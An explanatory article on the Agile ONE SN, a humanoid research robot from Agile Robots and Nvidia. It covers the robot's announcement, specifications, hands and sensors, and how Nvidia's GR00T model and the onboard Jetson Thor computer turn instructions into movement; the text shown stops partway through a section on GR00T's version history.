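# Agile ONE SN: the research humanoid from Agile Robots and Nvidia

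## What was announced, and by whom

The Agile ONE SN is a humanoid research robot intended for laboratories at universities and companies. It is 1.4 metres tall and has two legs, two arms and two five-fingered hands. Agile Robots, a robot maker in Munich, and the American chipmaker Nvidia presented it on 21 October 2026 at GTC Berlin, an Nvidia developer conference. Agile Robots makes the robot, while Nvidia supplies the onboard computer and AI software and helped choose the robot's parts. The Agile ONE SN is not yet on sale.

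Nvidia announced the robot as part of a larger expansion of Isaac, its development platform for robots. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, reports that the expansion also included datasets, new software for running robots and an update to the tools for training them. Isaac Lab 3.0, the training software, was generally available that day, according to *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, said that "the ChatGPT moment for robotics is fast approaching". 杨 (2026), in *黄仁勋：与思灵机器人合作的人形机器人参考样机预计明年第一季度推出*, reported for a Chinese business daily that Huang said on stage the robot itself would come out in the first quarter of 2027, with the computer already installed and the software integrated.

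In its own announcement, Agile called the SN a "humanoid reference platform", a term explained below. It said the platform was based on two Nvidia products, Isaac GR00T and Jetson Thor. Isaac GR00T is the part of Isaac meant for humanoids, and includes AI models of the same name. Jetson Thor is a computer small enough for a robot to carry. Agile also planned to add a third Nvidia product, the safety system Halos. In a later release, dated 3 November, Agile Robots (2026) described the event in Berlin as a joint launch with Nvidia.

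Agile's chief executive, Zhaopeng Chen, gave the most specific statements about production in an interview with Reuters on the day of the launch. According to *Germany’s Agile to make up to 2,000 humanoid robots with Nvidia* (2026), the company plans to start production before the end of 2026 and expects to make 1,000 to 2,000 of its small humanoids in 2027. Reuters lists Stanford University and ETH Zurich among the potential customers, though Agile itself claims only "interest" from the two, not orders.

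### The two companies

Chen founded Agile Robots in 2018 with Peter Meusel, a colleague from the German Aerospace Center, whose robotics institute has long built lightweight arms and many-jointed hands. 智东西's *566亿人形机器人独角兽诞生！曝软银、英伟达投了哈工大学霸* (2026), a profile from a Chinese technology outlet, traces Chen's path from the robotics institute of the Harbin Institute of Technology to deputy head of a laboratory at the German centre. It also lists company headquarters in both Munich and Beijing, while most Western reports mention only Munich.

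Agile Robots added humanoids to its business recently, when it already offered most of the parts of one. Telecompaper's *Agile Robots raises USD 500 million in SoftBank-led funding round* lists mobile robots, robotic arms, hands and AI models for industrial automation among the company's products. According to 智东西, it also makes components such as motors, gears and sensors. It owns Franka Robotics, a maker of robot arms, according to TrustList's *Agile Robots raises $500m in SoftBank-led round at $8.5bn*.

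Nvidia, by contrast, sells the computers on which other firms train and run their robots. It also publishes models and simulation software for the same purpose, but leaves the finished robot to others. Rojas compares this with Nvidia's business in AI data centres, where it also provides the layer on which customers build. The approach has brought in much of the European robotics industry. The Berlin announcement names ABB Robotics, KUKA, NEURA Robotics and Universal Robots as firms building on Isaac, and several of them compete with one another and with Agile.

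Nvidia has a commercial motive for specifying a research robot, and it is compatible with the scientific one. A laboratory that learns to work on the SN also learns to work with Nvidia's models, simulator and computer, and a robot skill developed there will run most easily on other machines that use the same technology.

The two companies had worked together before the Berlin launch. Agile trained the AI of its first humanoid in the Industrial AI Cloud, a German computing centre run by Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia with about 10,000 Nvidia processors, according to heise online's *Munich robotics company Agile Robots showcases its first humanoid robot*. Three weeks after the SN's launch, Nvidia invested in Agile.

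### What a reference platform is for

A humanoid is a robot shaped roughly like a human body. The usual argument for this shape is that people have built factories, stairs, door handles and tools to fit themselves, so a robot of similar shape can in principle use them unchanged. But the shape also makes the robot more complex. A robot on two legs, for example, generally falls over when its software crashes, unlike a wheeled robot with one arm.

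Engineers measure this complexity in degrees of freedom, the independent ways a robot can move. Each is usually one joint turning about one axis. A door hinge has one degree of freedom, and a human shoulder has three because the upper arm can swing forward, lift sideways and twist. The SN's body has 31 and each hand has 20, which gives Agile's total of 71. Reports that give 31 leave out the hands.

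The robot's software has to compute the next movement of all these joints many times a second. In current research, it increasingly does this with a policy, a rule it has learned rather than one a programmer wrote. The policy takes in what the robot senses at a given moment (camera images, the angle of every joint, perhaps the pressure on the fingertips) and outputs the next movement. The same robot can run different policies for different tasks, such as opening a drawer or folding a towel.

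A policy that works on one robot will usually fail on another with longer arms, different fingers or a camera mounted a few centimetres higher, because the same output produces a different movement and the same scene produces a different image. This is the appeal of a reference platform, a fixed combination of robot, computer and software that many laboratories can buy. Nvidia presented an earlier one in June 2026, with a body from the Chinese maker Unitree, and said at the time that its purpose was to give researchers "a single, open platform".

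The alternative, assembling a robot from parts, is slower than it sounds. Suppose a laboratory buys a walking body from one company, hands from a second, cameras from a third and a computer from a fourth. Each part has its own software and its own way of sending data. The laboratory has to synchronize the camera images with the joint readings, or the policy will learn from images of where the hand used to be. It has to measure the exact position of each camera. It also has to retune the balance controller, because the new hands differ in weight from the ones the body's maker tuned it for. Much of the training happens in simulation, so the laboratory needs a simulated copy of the whole robot, which it has to build itself because nobody else has one. Replacing a part later means redoing some of this work.

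Estimates of how much time a ready-made robot saves vary widely, mainly because they refer to different jobs. In *I Am GR00T*, an article about the June robot, Bild describes laboratories that spend "years and millions of dollars" developing a robot's motors, balancing software and hands before they get to their intended research. Spencer Huang, Nvidia's product director for robotics, told Reuters that the smaller job of getting separately bought components to work together takes two or three months. He described the ready-made system as "already 80% of the way there". Nvidia also says that connecting the tools for data collection, simulation, training and deployment could take days instead of weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Agile Robots’ Agile ONE SN Pairs Nvidia Tech With Two Wuji Hands* (2026).

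None of these was measured on the SN. Nvidia's two estimates seem plausible given the chores listed above, but Nvidia is a supplier and made them before any customer had a robot to set up. They also cover only the start of a project. A laboratory with a working SN still has to collect data and train policies, and may well want to swap the hands after all.

### Agile ONE, ONE S and ONE SN

Agile has given three robots nearly the same name, and press reports do not always keep them apart.

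The Agile ONE, without a suffix, is the full-size model for factories. Agile launched it on 19 November 2025 as its first humanoid, for work alongside people and other robots, and promised to manufacture it in-house in Germany (Agile Robots, 2025). It is 174 centimetres tall and weighs 69 kilograms, according to RoboHorizon's *Agile ONE Arrives to Punch the Clock in Germany* (2025).

The Agile ONE S is a small humanoid, 1.4 metres tall. According to Reuters, the size makes it easier and safer for researchers to handle. Agile treats the S as a separate model, and Chen's production plan covers both the S and the research version.

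The Agile ONE SN is that same small body in what Reuters calls a "jointly specified configuration", with the N standing for Nvidia. This means that the two companies agreed on what the robot includes, so that those parts are present for Nvidia's software to use. Reuters names the hands, the cameras and the Jetson Thor computer. 凤凰网科技 gives a longer list, including cameras on the head and wrists, a laser scanner for measuring distances and a sensor for the robot's own tilt and acceleration. As part of the configuration, the SN also ships with version 1.7 of the GR00T model, a whole-body controller and a worked example that covers the steps from recording a demonstration to testing on the robot, as reported in Gasgoo's *Agile Robots and NVIDIA Unveil Agile ONE SN Humanoid Robot for Research* (2026).

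The SN combines a body from Agile, hands from Wuji of Shenzhen, and a computer and AI model from Nvidia, so it is more of a group product than its name suggests. The use of Wuji's hands is a little surprising, because Agile makes robotic hands itself and in 2025 advertised the Agile ONE as having "the world's most dexterous robotic hand".

Agile says that developers can carry skills from the SN over to the full-size Agile ONE. This is probably a large part of the company's reason for making the SN, since research done elsewhere would then contribute to its industrial product. The transfer claim needs a demonstration more than any other in the announcement. The two robots differ in height by 34 centimetres, and Agile launched the larger one with its own AI system, built in several layers from task planning down to fine motor control. For the reasons given above, a policy from the small robot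 will not run on the large one without changes. The recorded data, simulated tasks and training method could carry over more easily, with some further training on the larger body.

### The dates

According to Chen, the S and the SN will go into production by the end of 2026. Agile's announcement gives early 2027 as the date of availability, which Gasgoo applies to both small models. Huang's date is slightly stricter, the "first quarter" of that year. The dates are compatible, but they leave at most a few months between the first robots produced and the first sales.

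By early December there was no sign that production had begun. Rojas, writing on 5 December 2026, still gave early 2027 as the availability date and reported no start of manufacturing. This is weak evidence, since a company can start production without telling the press, but Chen's date was then less than four weeks away.

The summary of *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a different year, with Agile planning about 2,000 humanoids in 2026. That is probably a mistake for 2027, since the small humanoids enter production only at the end of 2026. The Reuters report is also more reliable because it is based on an interview with Chen.

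The early-2027 date may not apply to the Halos safety system, so the first robots could come without it. Halos had not yet been integrated in October. Agile described the integration as planned in its announcement, but Gasgoo wrote only that the company was "exploring" it.

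## The body, the hands and the sensors

The published figures for the Agile ONE SN come from Agile Robots and Nvidia, and no outside laboratory has yet released measurements of the robot. Gasgoo printed the longest list of figures, and 凤凰网科技 adds details about the hands.

| Property | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Height | 1.4 m |
| Weight | 34, 40 or 43 kg, depending on the report |
| Degrees of freedom | 31 in the body, 20 in each hand |
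| Highest joint torque | 140 newton-metres |
| Payload | 3 kg per arm |
| Hands | two WUJI Hand 2, with touch sensors and force control at 1 kHz |
| Sensors | colour-and-depth camera in the head, wrist cameras, 3D lidar, inertial measurement unit |
| Wireless links | Wi-Fi 7, Bluetooth |
| Battery life | no figure |
| Walking speed | no figure |

### Size, weight and running time

The SN is 1.4 metres tall, about the height of a ten-year-old child. If its proportions are roughly human, a laboratory bench 90 centimetres high comes up to its elbows, which is a good height for handling objects. It can't reach the upper shelves of a normal cupboard.

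Sources give different weights, and none explains the difference. Reuters gives about 34 kilograms for the S and the SN together. 凤凰网科技, reporting Nvidia's announcement, gives 40 kilograms for the Agile ONE S body. Gasgoo gives 43 kilograms for the SN, and Spider's Web's *Nvidia uczy roboty prawdziwej pracy. Zobaczcie ich nowego humanoida* (2026) attributes that figure to the manufacturer.

The hands are too light to account for the whole difference between the 40-kilogram and 43-kilogram figures. Humanoid.Guide's directory entry *WUJI HAND 2* lists the weight of one hand as 0.6 kilograms in one place and 0.9 in another, so a pair adds between 1.2 and 1.8 kilograms. The computer or extra sensors could make up the rest, but *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台，联合思灵推出人形参考平台 Agile ONE SN* (杨, 2026) gives 40 kilograms as the weight of the whole machine. Reuters gives an even lower figure, which may leave out the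 battery or refer to an earlier prototype.

A similar robot provides a rough check on the weight. 3DMart's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Agent*, a reseller's page, lists a Chinese humanoid that is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms with its battery. Scaled up proportionally to 1.4 metres, it would weigh about 42 kilograms, which is weak evidence for the two higher figures. For now, 43 kilograms is the best working value for the SN because it refers to this model and apparently comes from its maker.

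The difference matters because a policy trained on a simulated robot nine kilograms too light will learn to balance for the wrong weight. Agile's simulation files should resolve the discrepancy, since such files normally list a mass for every part of the robot.

Battery life matters at least as much to a laboratory, since it limits how many demonstrations a team can record before recharging. Other robots give only a rough idea of the SN's battery life. Rainbow Robotics' *Technical Specifications* describes a wheeled research robot of the same height with a 1,270 watt-hour battery, which would last about two and a half hours at an assumed average draw of 500 watts. The SN needs power to hold itself up on two legs, even when it stands still.

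Agile Robots' *The next evolution in Physical AI* gives a speed of 2 metres per second for the full-size Agile ONE. That figure does not apply to a smaller robot with shorter legs.

### Where the 71 degrees of freedom are

The robot has 71 degrees of freedom, 31 in the body and 40 in the two hands, which together weigh less than two kilograms. Researchers can largely ignore the hands when studying how the robot walks, but have to control all 40 hand joints to study how it ties a knot.

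None of the published lists breaks down the body's 31 joints by body part. A humanoid from another maker, LimX Dynamics, also has 31, with six in each leg, seven in each arm, three in the waist and two in the neck. The SN may well have the same layout. An arm needs at least six joints to put its hand at any position and angle within reach, because position takes three numbers and orientation another three. A seventh lets the elbow swing to one side while the hand stays where it is. This helps the robot reach around an obstacle, but the software has to choose among many arm postures that put the hand in the same place.

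These counts can mislead, because not every moving joint has its own motor. For example, the hand in AgiBot's *OmniHand Technical Specifications* (2026) has 16 degrees of freedom, but only 10 are active, and the other joints move along with those. Wuji's first-generation hand had 20 active joints, four in each finger, according to the reseller MYBOTSHOP's page *Wuji Robotic Hand v1.0*. The Hand 2 also has 20 joints, probably all active.

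The full-size Agile ONE also has 71 degrees of freedom, according to Electronics360's *Human-like robot promises to reshape the factory floor* (2026). The match may be a coincidence, and it may not make moving skills between the two robots easier. Agile's own hand has 21 joints. If all of them count towards the total, the large robot has 42 in its two hands and 29 in its body, and its joints do not correspond one to one with those of the SN.

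### Why the payload is so small

Torque is turning force, measured as force times distance from the axis. A joint that produces 140 newton-metres could hold about 14 kilograms at the end of a one-metre horizontal bar. A 3-kilogram payload seems very low by comparison.

To hold an object still, the shoulder needs a torque equal to the object's mass, times 9.81 for gravity, times its horizontal distance from the shoulder. For 3 kilograms at half a metre, that is about 15 newton-metres. The shoulder also has to hold up the arm, whose mass neither company has published. The following example assumes a straight, horizontal arm of 3 kilograms with its weight centred halfway along, and a hand of 0.6 kilograms at the end.

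| Part | Mass | Distance from shoulder | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 3.0 kg | 0.50 m | 14.7 Nm |
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 0.50 m | 2.9 Nm |
| Arm | 3.0 kg | 0.25 m | 7.4 Nm |
| Total | | | 25.0 Nm |

About two fifths of the torque goes into holding up the robot's own arm and hand. The total rises to 30 newton-metres if the reach is 60 centimetres instead of 50. Lifting the object briskly, instead of just holding it, adds perhaps another 6 newton-metres.

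Even so, a shoulder with 140 newton-metres of torque could hold about 26 kilograms at half a metre. The most likely explanation is that the shoulder has far less. Gasgoo's figure is for the strongest joint, and in a walking robot the strongest joints are usually in the legs. For the Unitree H1, a larger humanoid, the reseller FB Technology lists about 360 newton-metres at the knee, 220 at the hip and only 75 in the arm. If the SN had the same proportions, with 140 at the knee, its shoulder would reach about 29 newton-metres, barely more than the example requires.

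A motor also can't sustain its peak torque for long. Even when it only holds a weight still, the current through it produces heat, and after a while it has to reduce its force or overheat. According to *Motor Unit*, a page from the manual of the Shadow Hand, a well-known research hand, one of the hand's motors can pull a tendon with 110 newtons at full power, but only 65 newtons is safe continuously. The SN's payload rating therefore means little, because it specifies neither a reach nor a duration.

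Balance also limits what the SN can carry. If the robot weighs 43 kilograms and holds 3 kilograms in each hand half a metre in front of it, the combined centre of mass of the robot and its load moves forward by about 6 centimetres. The robot has to lean back to keep it above its feet.

For a robot of this size, 3 kilograms is a normal rating. Rainbow Robotics gives the same figure for each arm of its 1.4-metre robot, while the full-size Agile ONE can carry up to 20 kilograms, according to heise online. Three kilograms is enough for a full kettle or a cordless drill, but not for a crate of bottles. Laboratories may want to ask whether the rating includes the hand, because makers of industrial arms usually count whatever is attached to the end of the arm. If it does, about 2.4 kilograms would remain for the object.

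### How the WUJI Hand 2 works

Designers of robotic hands must decide where to put the motors. The Shadow Hand has twenty motors in the forearm, each of which moves a joint by pulling on a pair of tendons. The American-Norwegian firm 1X also puts motors in the forearm of its household humanoid, as described in Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. This placement keeps the fingers slim and leaves room for stronger motors, but it takes up the forearm, and tendons stretch and wear.

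Wuji puts the motors in the fingers. In its first-generation hand, a small brushless motor in each finger joint turned the joint directly. Humanoid.Guide lists direct drive for the Hand 2 as well. This type of hand is self-contained, so a robot maker can attach it to an existing arm. It is also easier to repair, according to an engineer who presented a similar hand in *New 5-finger, 20 DOF HX5-D20 hand with ROS 2* and said its fingers can be swapped "with just a few screws". But a motor small enough to fit in a finger is weak. MYBOTSHOP gives a fingertip force of about 15 newtons for the first Wuji hand, while Honda claims 50 newtons for its own hand.

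The Hand 2's joints are back-drivable, so a push on a finger turns its motor. This lets a finger that hits the edge of a table give way instead of breaking. It also lets the electronics estimate the force on a finger from the motor current, though friction makes the estimate rough.

Humanoid.Guide describes the control method as a hybrid of force and position. In the usual form of this method, the software sends each joint a target angle, and the controller calculates the torque like this:

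torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) + damping × (target speed − actual speed) + extra torque

If a finger closes on a plastic cup, the cup might stop it 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) short of its target. With a stiffness of 0.5 newton-metres per radian, the joint then applies a torque of 0.1 newton-metres. At a fingertip 5 centimetres away, that is a force of 2 newtons, about the weight of 200 grams. A higher stiffness makes the finger more precise but also makes it grip harder, so it is more likely to crush the cup.

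The hand updates its force control a thousand times a second. A fingertip moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 0.2 millimetres between updates. If the hand had to wait for the next image from a camera running at 30 frames a second, the fingertip would move almost 7 millimetres, enough to dent a cup or knock it over. The fast loop in the hand can therefore handle contact while the policy sends new targets at a slower rate.

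The Hand 2 makes a thousand corrections a second, but its published descriptions don't include the smallest force it can detect, the range of forces it can measure or the load its sensors can survive. AgiBot's data sheet includes all three for its own hand. The touch sensors, which cover the fingertips, the palm and the back of the hand, resolve 0.1 newtons (the weight of about 10 grams), measure from 0 to 20 newtons and survive 200 newtons.

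It is also not quite certain which version of the hand the SN will have. Wuji Technology's public collection of simulation models, *wuji-description*, contains a Hand 2.1 and a Hand 2.2. Only the 2.2 has touch sensors, one pad on each fingertip. Nvidia lists touch among the SN's features, so the robot will presumably have the 2.2 or a later version. In November 2026 Wuji still labelled the documentation of both versions beta, although Humanoid.Guide lists the hand as in production.

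One pad per fingertip is enough to detect that a finger has touched something and roughly how hard, but it does not cover the palm or the sides of the fingers, which people use constantly, for instance to hold a hammer. Queen Mary University of London's *Robotic hand with human-like touch set to revolutionise dexterous manipulation* presents a research hand with touch sensors over 70% of its surface. A laboratory that studies touch may find the SN's hands limiting.

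Other laboratories may not need 20 joints per hand. 雷峰网's *WRC 上，我们看到的关于灵巧手的真相*, a trade report from August 2026, notes that touch sensing has become standard in dexterous hands, but that the hands in practical use rely on few degrees of freedom. Each additional joint has to be controlled and can fail. Extra joints are easier to justify on a research robot, because a laboratory can lock the joints it does not need but cannot add missing ones.

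The available durability figures are for the first-generation hand. MYBOTSHOP gives a service life of more than 300,000 grasps, with internal tests reaching about a million. Humanoid.Guide attributes these numbers to Wuji. A laboratory that recorded one grasp every ten seconds for six hours a day would reach 300,000 after about 139 days, so even a hand that met the specification could wear out within a year of heavy use. The listing does not give the weight of the grasped objects. Honda claims more than 450,000 cycles for its hand, but the two tests may have been quite different.

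The first-generation hand also survived drops from about 80 centimetres, and its mount twisted loose under a hard impact to protect the mechanism. Dropping the hand alone is a much milder test than having the whole robot fall onto its hands. These results may not apply to the Hand 2, and no cycle count has been published for it.

### Why another firm's hands?

No source explains why the robot uses Wuji's hands, including an EconoTimes article that is largely about the hands and names Wuji as the supplier. Agile's own hand has both force and touch sensors, so its specifications suggest it would have been suitable.

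Agile and Nvidia specified the configuration together, so the choice of hands may not have been Agile's alone. Wuji publishes models of its hands for several simulators, including Nvidia's Isaac Sim, so laboratories do not have to build their own models. It is unknown whether the availability of these models influenced the decision.

### What the sensors measure, and where they fail

Picking a screw out of a box shows why the robot needs several kinds of sensor. The head camera finds the box and the screw, but as the arm reaches in, the hand blocks the camera's view of the screw when precision matters most. The wrist camera can guide the last few centimetres, until the closing fingers block its view too. After that, only the sensors in the fingertips and finger joints provide information about the screw.

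The head camera is an RGB-D camera, which records a distance as well as a colour for each point of the image. Many such cameras have two lenses and calculate the distance to an object from its shift between the two images. The error then grows with the square of the distance. With lenses 5 centimetres apart and typical optics, a camera that is off by 8 millimetres at one metre is off by about 7 centimetres at three. These cameras have difficulty measuring glass, shiny metal and plain white walls at any distance, because they find no reliable pattern to match. If the software's value for the camera's angle is wrong by one degree, the hand misses an object 60 centimetres away by a centimetre.

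The wrist cameras move with the hands, so they have a close view of the object from a useful angle. But fast movements blur their images, and the whole picture changes whenever the arm moves, so a policy has to learn to distinguish the camera's own movement from movement in the scene.

The 3D lidar measures distance by sending out laser light and timing its return. It works in the dark and covers a wide area, which makes it suitable for mapping a room and avoiding furniture. It is of little use for guiding the hands, because it can miss small objects. If neighbouring beams are half a degree apart, the measured points are almost 2 centimetres apart at two metres, which is wide enough to miss a screw. Lidar also commonly has trouble detecting glass doors, since most of the light passes straight through them.

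The inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation. It is the most important sensor for balance because it detects within milliseconds that the robot is starting to tip, sooner than a camera could. It cannot track the robot's position on its own, because small errors add up quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimated position off by half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. The robot has to correct this estimate with the lidar, the cameras and the angles of its leg joints.

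None of the published lists includes force sensors in the SN's wrists or feet. The full-size Agile ONE has force-torque sensors in its joints, according to heise online. The lists are short, so the SN may have them too. If it does not, a researcher who wants the robot to wipe a table with steady pressure will have to estimate the force from the motor currents and fingertip pads, and the balance software will have to estimate from the leg joints how hard each foot is pressing on the ground.

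## From an instruction to a movement: the onboard computer and the GR00T model

Suppose a cup and a tray stand on a table in front of the SN, and a researcher types "put the cup on the tray". GR00T 1.7 turns this sentence into movement. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Nvidia offers the model for download and has described its design in some detail.

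No one has published results for the model on the SN. When Nvidia (2026) released an early version in April as GR00T N1.7, it listed three machines it had validated the model on: the Unitree G1 humanoid, AgiBot's Genie 1 and a pair of tabletop arms called YAM. The success rates below therefore come from other robots, though some of the timings come from the type of computer the SN carries.

### From the camera image to the joint angles

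GR00T 1.7 has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About two thirds belong to a vision-language network, which processes the images and the instruction. Most of the rest belong to an action network, which produces the movements. Nvidia calls these networks System 2 and System 1, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow and fast thinking.

The vision-language network first cuts each camera image into patches and turns them into tokens, lists of numbers that the later layers can process. In the first version of the model, according to *GR00T N1* (2025), the network shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels and turned it into 64 tokens. If such an image shows a metre of table, each pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres, so a cup handle one centimetre thick is about two pixels wide. GR00T 1.7 accepts images of any resolution and, according to Nvidia's forum announcement,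 keeps their original proportions.

The network then processes the image tokens together with the words of the instruction, which lets it connect "cup" with the right part of the picture. It learned such connections from images and text on the internet, before any robot training. It outputs more lists of numbers for the action network, rather than a sentence or coordinates for the cup. In the first version, Nvidia took these lists from the twelfth layer of the language model instead of the last. This made the model faster and raised its success rate.

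To track where the arms are, the action network also receives the joint angles, joint speeds and hand positions. Because robots have different joints, GR00T uses small translator networks for each type of robot. One converts the robot's readings into a common format, and another converts the result back into commands for that robot's motors. The SN will need its own translators, trained on data from the SN. Seeed Studio's *Deploy Full-Weight GR00T N1.7 with TensorRT on JetPack 7.2*, a tutorial for a smaller Nvidia computer, splits the model into seven components and prepares each one separately.

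The result is a short sequence of actions (16 in the first version), often called an action chunk. For the cup, the early actions might move the hand forward a centimetre at a time, and the later ones might start to close the fingers. While the robot carries them out, the model receives new images and the same instruction, and computes the next sequence. The model keeps no written plan. The robot moves on from grasping to placing because the latest image shows the cup in its hand.

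Nvidia lists colour images, text and the robot's own state as inputs to GR00T 1.7, but not depth, lidar or touch. The published model therefore does not use several of the SN's sensors. Its only inputs that can indicate that the fingers have closed on the cup are the camera images and the positions of finger joints that stop early. A laboratory that wants the model to use the fingertip sensors will have to extend and retrain it, which is a research project in itself.

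### How the action network learns

The training data consists largely of demonstrations, each of which pairs what the robot sensed with what it did next. Simply training the network to predict the recorded action as closely as possible on average fails when there is more than one good way to do something. For example, if a glass stands between the hand and the cup, and half the demonstrators reached around it to the left and half to the right, the average of their movements would run into the glass.

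GR00T uses flow matching instead. The action network starts from random numbers and changes them, in a few steps, into one plausible movement. To learn this, it practises on recorded movements that the training software has mixed with noise:

Aᵗ = t·A + (1 − t)·ε

Training then reduces the following quantity, called the loss:

L = E ‖ v(Φ, Aᵗ, q) − (A − ε) ‖²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | the recorded sequence of actions |
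| ε | random noise, with as many numbers as A |
| t | the share of the recording in the mixture, from 0 (pure noise) to almost 1 |
| Aᵗ | the mixture that the network receives |
| Φ | the output of the vision-language network |
| q | the robot's current state |
| v | the output of the action network |
| E | the average over many recordings, noise samples and values of t |

*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for its extension of GR00T N1.7; the memory it adds is left out here. (*GR00T N1* prints the target as ε − A, which is probably a slip because it does not fit the sampling step in the same paper.) A − ε is the direction from the noise to the recorded movement, so the network learns to predict the direction from any mixture of the two towards a sensible action.

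If the correct value for one joint is 0.8 and the random starting value is −0.4, the direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. GR00T normally takes four steps, each a quarter of the predicted direction, so a perfectly trained network would move the value from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.8. The real network does this for all the joints and all the actions in the sequence at once. With a different random start, it may produce the other path around the glass, but it should not produce a path between the two.

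The loss measures how closely the output resembles the demonstrations. It does not measure whether the cup reaches the tray, so a grasp that misses the handle by five millimetres has a small loss even though it fails.

### Whole-body control

When the SN stretches out an arm, it has to shift its hips back to stay upright, and GR00T is too slow to control this. A standing robot is like a pencil balanced on its tip, falling faster the further it leans. If its centre of mass is 75 centimetres above the floor, a small lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds. A lean of one centimetre grows to about six in half a second if nothing corrects it.

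A faster program, the whole-body controller, therefore keeps the robot balanced. Usually, the AI model sends it targets for the arms and a direction and speed for walking. The controller combines these with the robot's measured tilt and joint angles, and computes a target angle for every joint in the legs, trunk and arms. Gasgoo doesn't report how often the SN's controller updates or which commands it accepts. Learned controllers for humanoids commonly run at about 50 updates a second, which would allow about ten corrections in the time a lean takes to double.

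| Program | Output | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T 1.7 | a short sequence of actions | about 7 to 25 on Jetson Thor |
| Whole-body controller | target angles for the body's joints | no figure for the SN; commonly about 50 |
| Force control in the hands | motor forces in the fingers | 1,000 |

Engineers usually train whole-body controllers by reinforcement learning in simulation. A simulated robot earns a higher reward the more closely it follows recorded human movements without falling. This used to take a lot of computing. SONIC, a leading controller of this kind, trained for seven days on 128 graphics processors. A newer method, *SuperMimic*, passed SONIC's score after three hours on a single, more powerful processor. Both figures come from SuperMimic's project page.

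SuperMimic saves time by training a second network to predict how the simulated robot responds to each command. Software can use this network to calculate how to adjust the controller for a higher reward, instead of finding out by trial and error. In a comparison on 129,514 recorded motions, SONIC failed on 179, while SuperMimic failed on none after 9.8 hours of training on two processors. These are the developers' own scores from simulation, though they also ran the controller on a real Unitree G1. If the method works as well on the SN, a laboratory that swaps the hands and changes the robot's weight could retrain the balance controller in an afternoon.

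### Jetson Thor and Isaac OS

All of this runs on Jetson Thor, a computer inside the robot. 凤凰网科技 gives its performance as 2,070 trillion operations a second with four-bit numbers, and its memory as 128 gigabytes. A four-bit number can take only 16 different values, but such coarse rounding does little harm in many layers of a neural network. The chip performs fewer operations a second with the more usual 16-bit numbers, so a robot program will rarely approach the maximum of 2,070 trillion.

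The memory is more than sufficient. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 6 gigabytes, less than 5% of the total. Speed is the tighter limit. Nvidia's own 16-billion-parameter robot model would fill only 32 gigabytes, yet Nvidia runs it on a workstation next to the robot and puts a 4-billion-parameter version on Jetson Thor, according to *Beyond VLAs*. However, a robot that depends on a workstation also depends on its wireless connection. Nvidia's *Humanoid Robots* names independence from the cloud as a main reason for a powerful onboard computer.

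Isaac OS is software meant to connect the AI model with the sensors, controllers and motors. Nvidia introduced it alongside the SN as an open-source product and built it on Holoscan, its existing software for processing streams of sensor data. 凤凰网科技 describes it as deterministic and real-time, meaning each step always finishes within a fixed time. A fast average isn't enough, because a balance program that usually needs 2 milliseconds but occasionally 60 would miss three corrections in a row at 50 updates a second.

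Isaac OS could also spare laboratories much of the work of synchronizing camera images with joint readings. If the arm moves at 50 centimetres a second and the image and joint reading are 40 milliseconds apart, the model receives a hand position that is off by 2 centimetres. But Gasgoo does not name Isaac OS in its list of the SN's software, and no one has yet demonstrated its timing on the SN.

### Does the next sequence arrive in time?

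A sequence of n actions played at f actions per second lasts n/f seconds. If the next sequence isn't ready by then, the robot has to stop and wait. Jiang and colleagues played 30 actions a second, and at that rate a sequence of 16 lasts 16/30 = 0.53 seconds. *GR00T N1* gives a rate of 120 a second, which shortens the same sequence to 0.13 seconds.

According to Nvidia's model card, GR00T N1.7 takes 144.9 milliseconds to compute one sequence on Jetson Thor with PyTorch, the standard research software, and 93.8 milliseconds with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks faster. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports reducing this to 39.9 milliseconds by using four-bit numbers in parts of the model, with no measurable loss in task success. The table shows how many actions the robot must have ready to cover each delay.

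| Software on Jetson Thor | Computing time | Actions needed at 30 per second | Actions needed at 120 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 144.9 ms | 5 | 18 |
| TensorRT | 93.8 ms | 3 | 12 |
| TensorRT, partly four-bit | 39.9 ms | 2 | 5 |

Even the slowest version easily keeps up at 30 actions a second. But at 120 a second, the PyTorch version would need 18 actions, so a sequence of 16 would run out too soon.

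The model card's times are for a single camera, and the SN has at least three. With TensorRT, the vision-language network accounts for 28.9 of the 93.8 milliseconds. If its time tripled, the total would be about 150 milliseconds, or about five actions at 30 a second. This is still fast enough, but a laboratory that wants quick reactions will probably choose the four-bit version.

Speed matters even when the robot never has to wait, because it acts on pictures that are already out of date. With TensorRT, a sequence starts about 94 milliseconds after the picture it is based on. The last of its 16 actions begins half a second later, when the picture is almost 0.6 seconds old. If someone is sliding the tray along the table at 20 centimetres a second, the tray has moved about 12 centimetres by then. Switching to a new sequence after every three actions reduces this to about 3 centimetres. But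 frequent switching can make the hand jerk back and forth, because one sequence may pass the glass on the left and the next on the right.

### From GR00T N1 to GR00T 2

Nvidia released GR00T N1, which has 2.2 billion parameters, in March 2025. Version N1.5 followed in June and learned more than N1 from a few examples. On simulated kitchen tasks with 30 demonstrations each, N1 scored 17.4 and N1.5 scored 47.5, according to Nvidia's *GR00T N1.5*. The gain on simulated humanoid tasks was much smaller, from 43.2 to 47.4.

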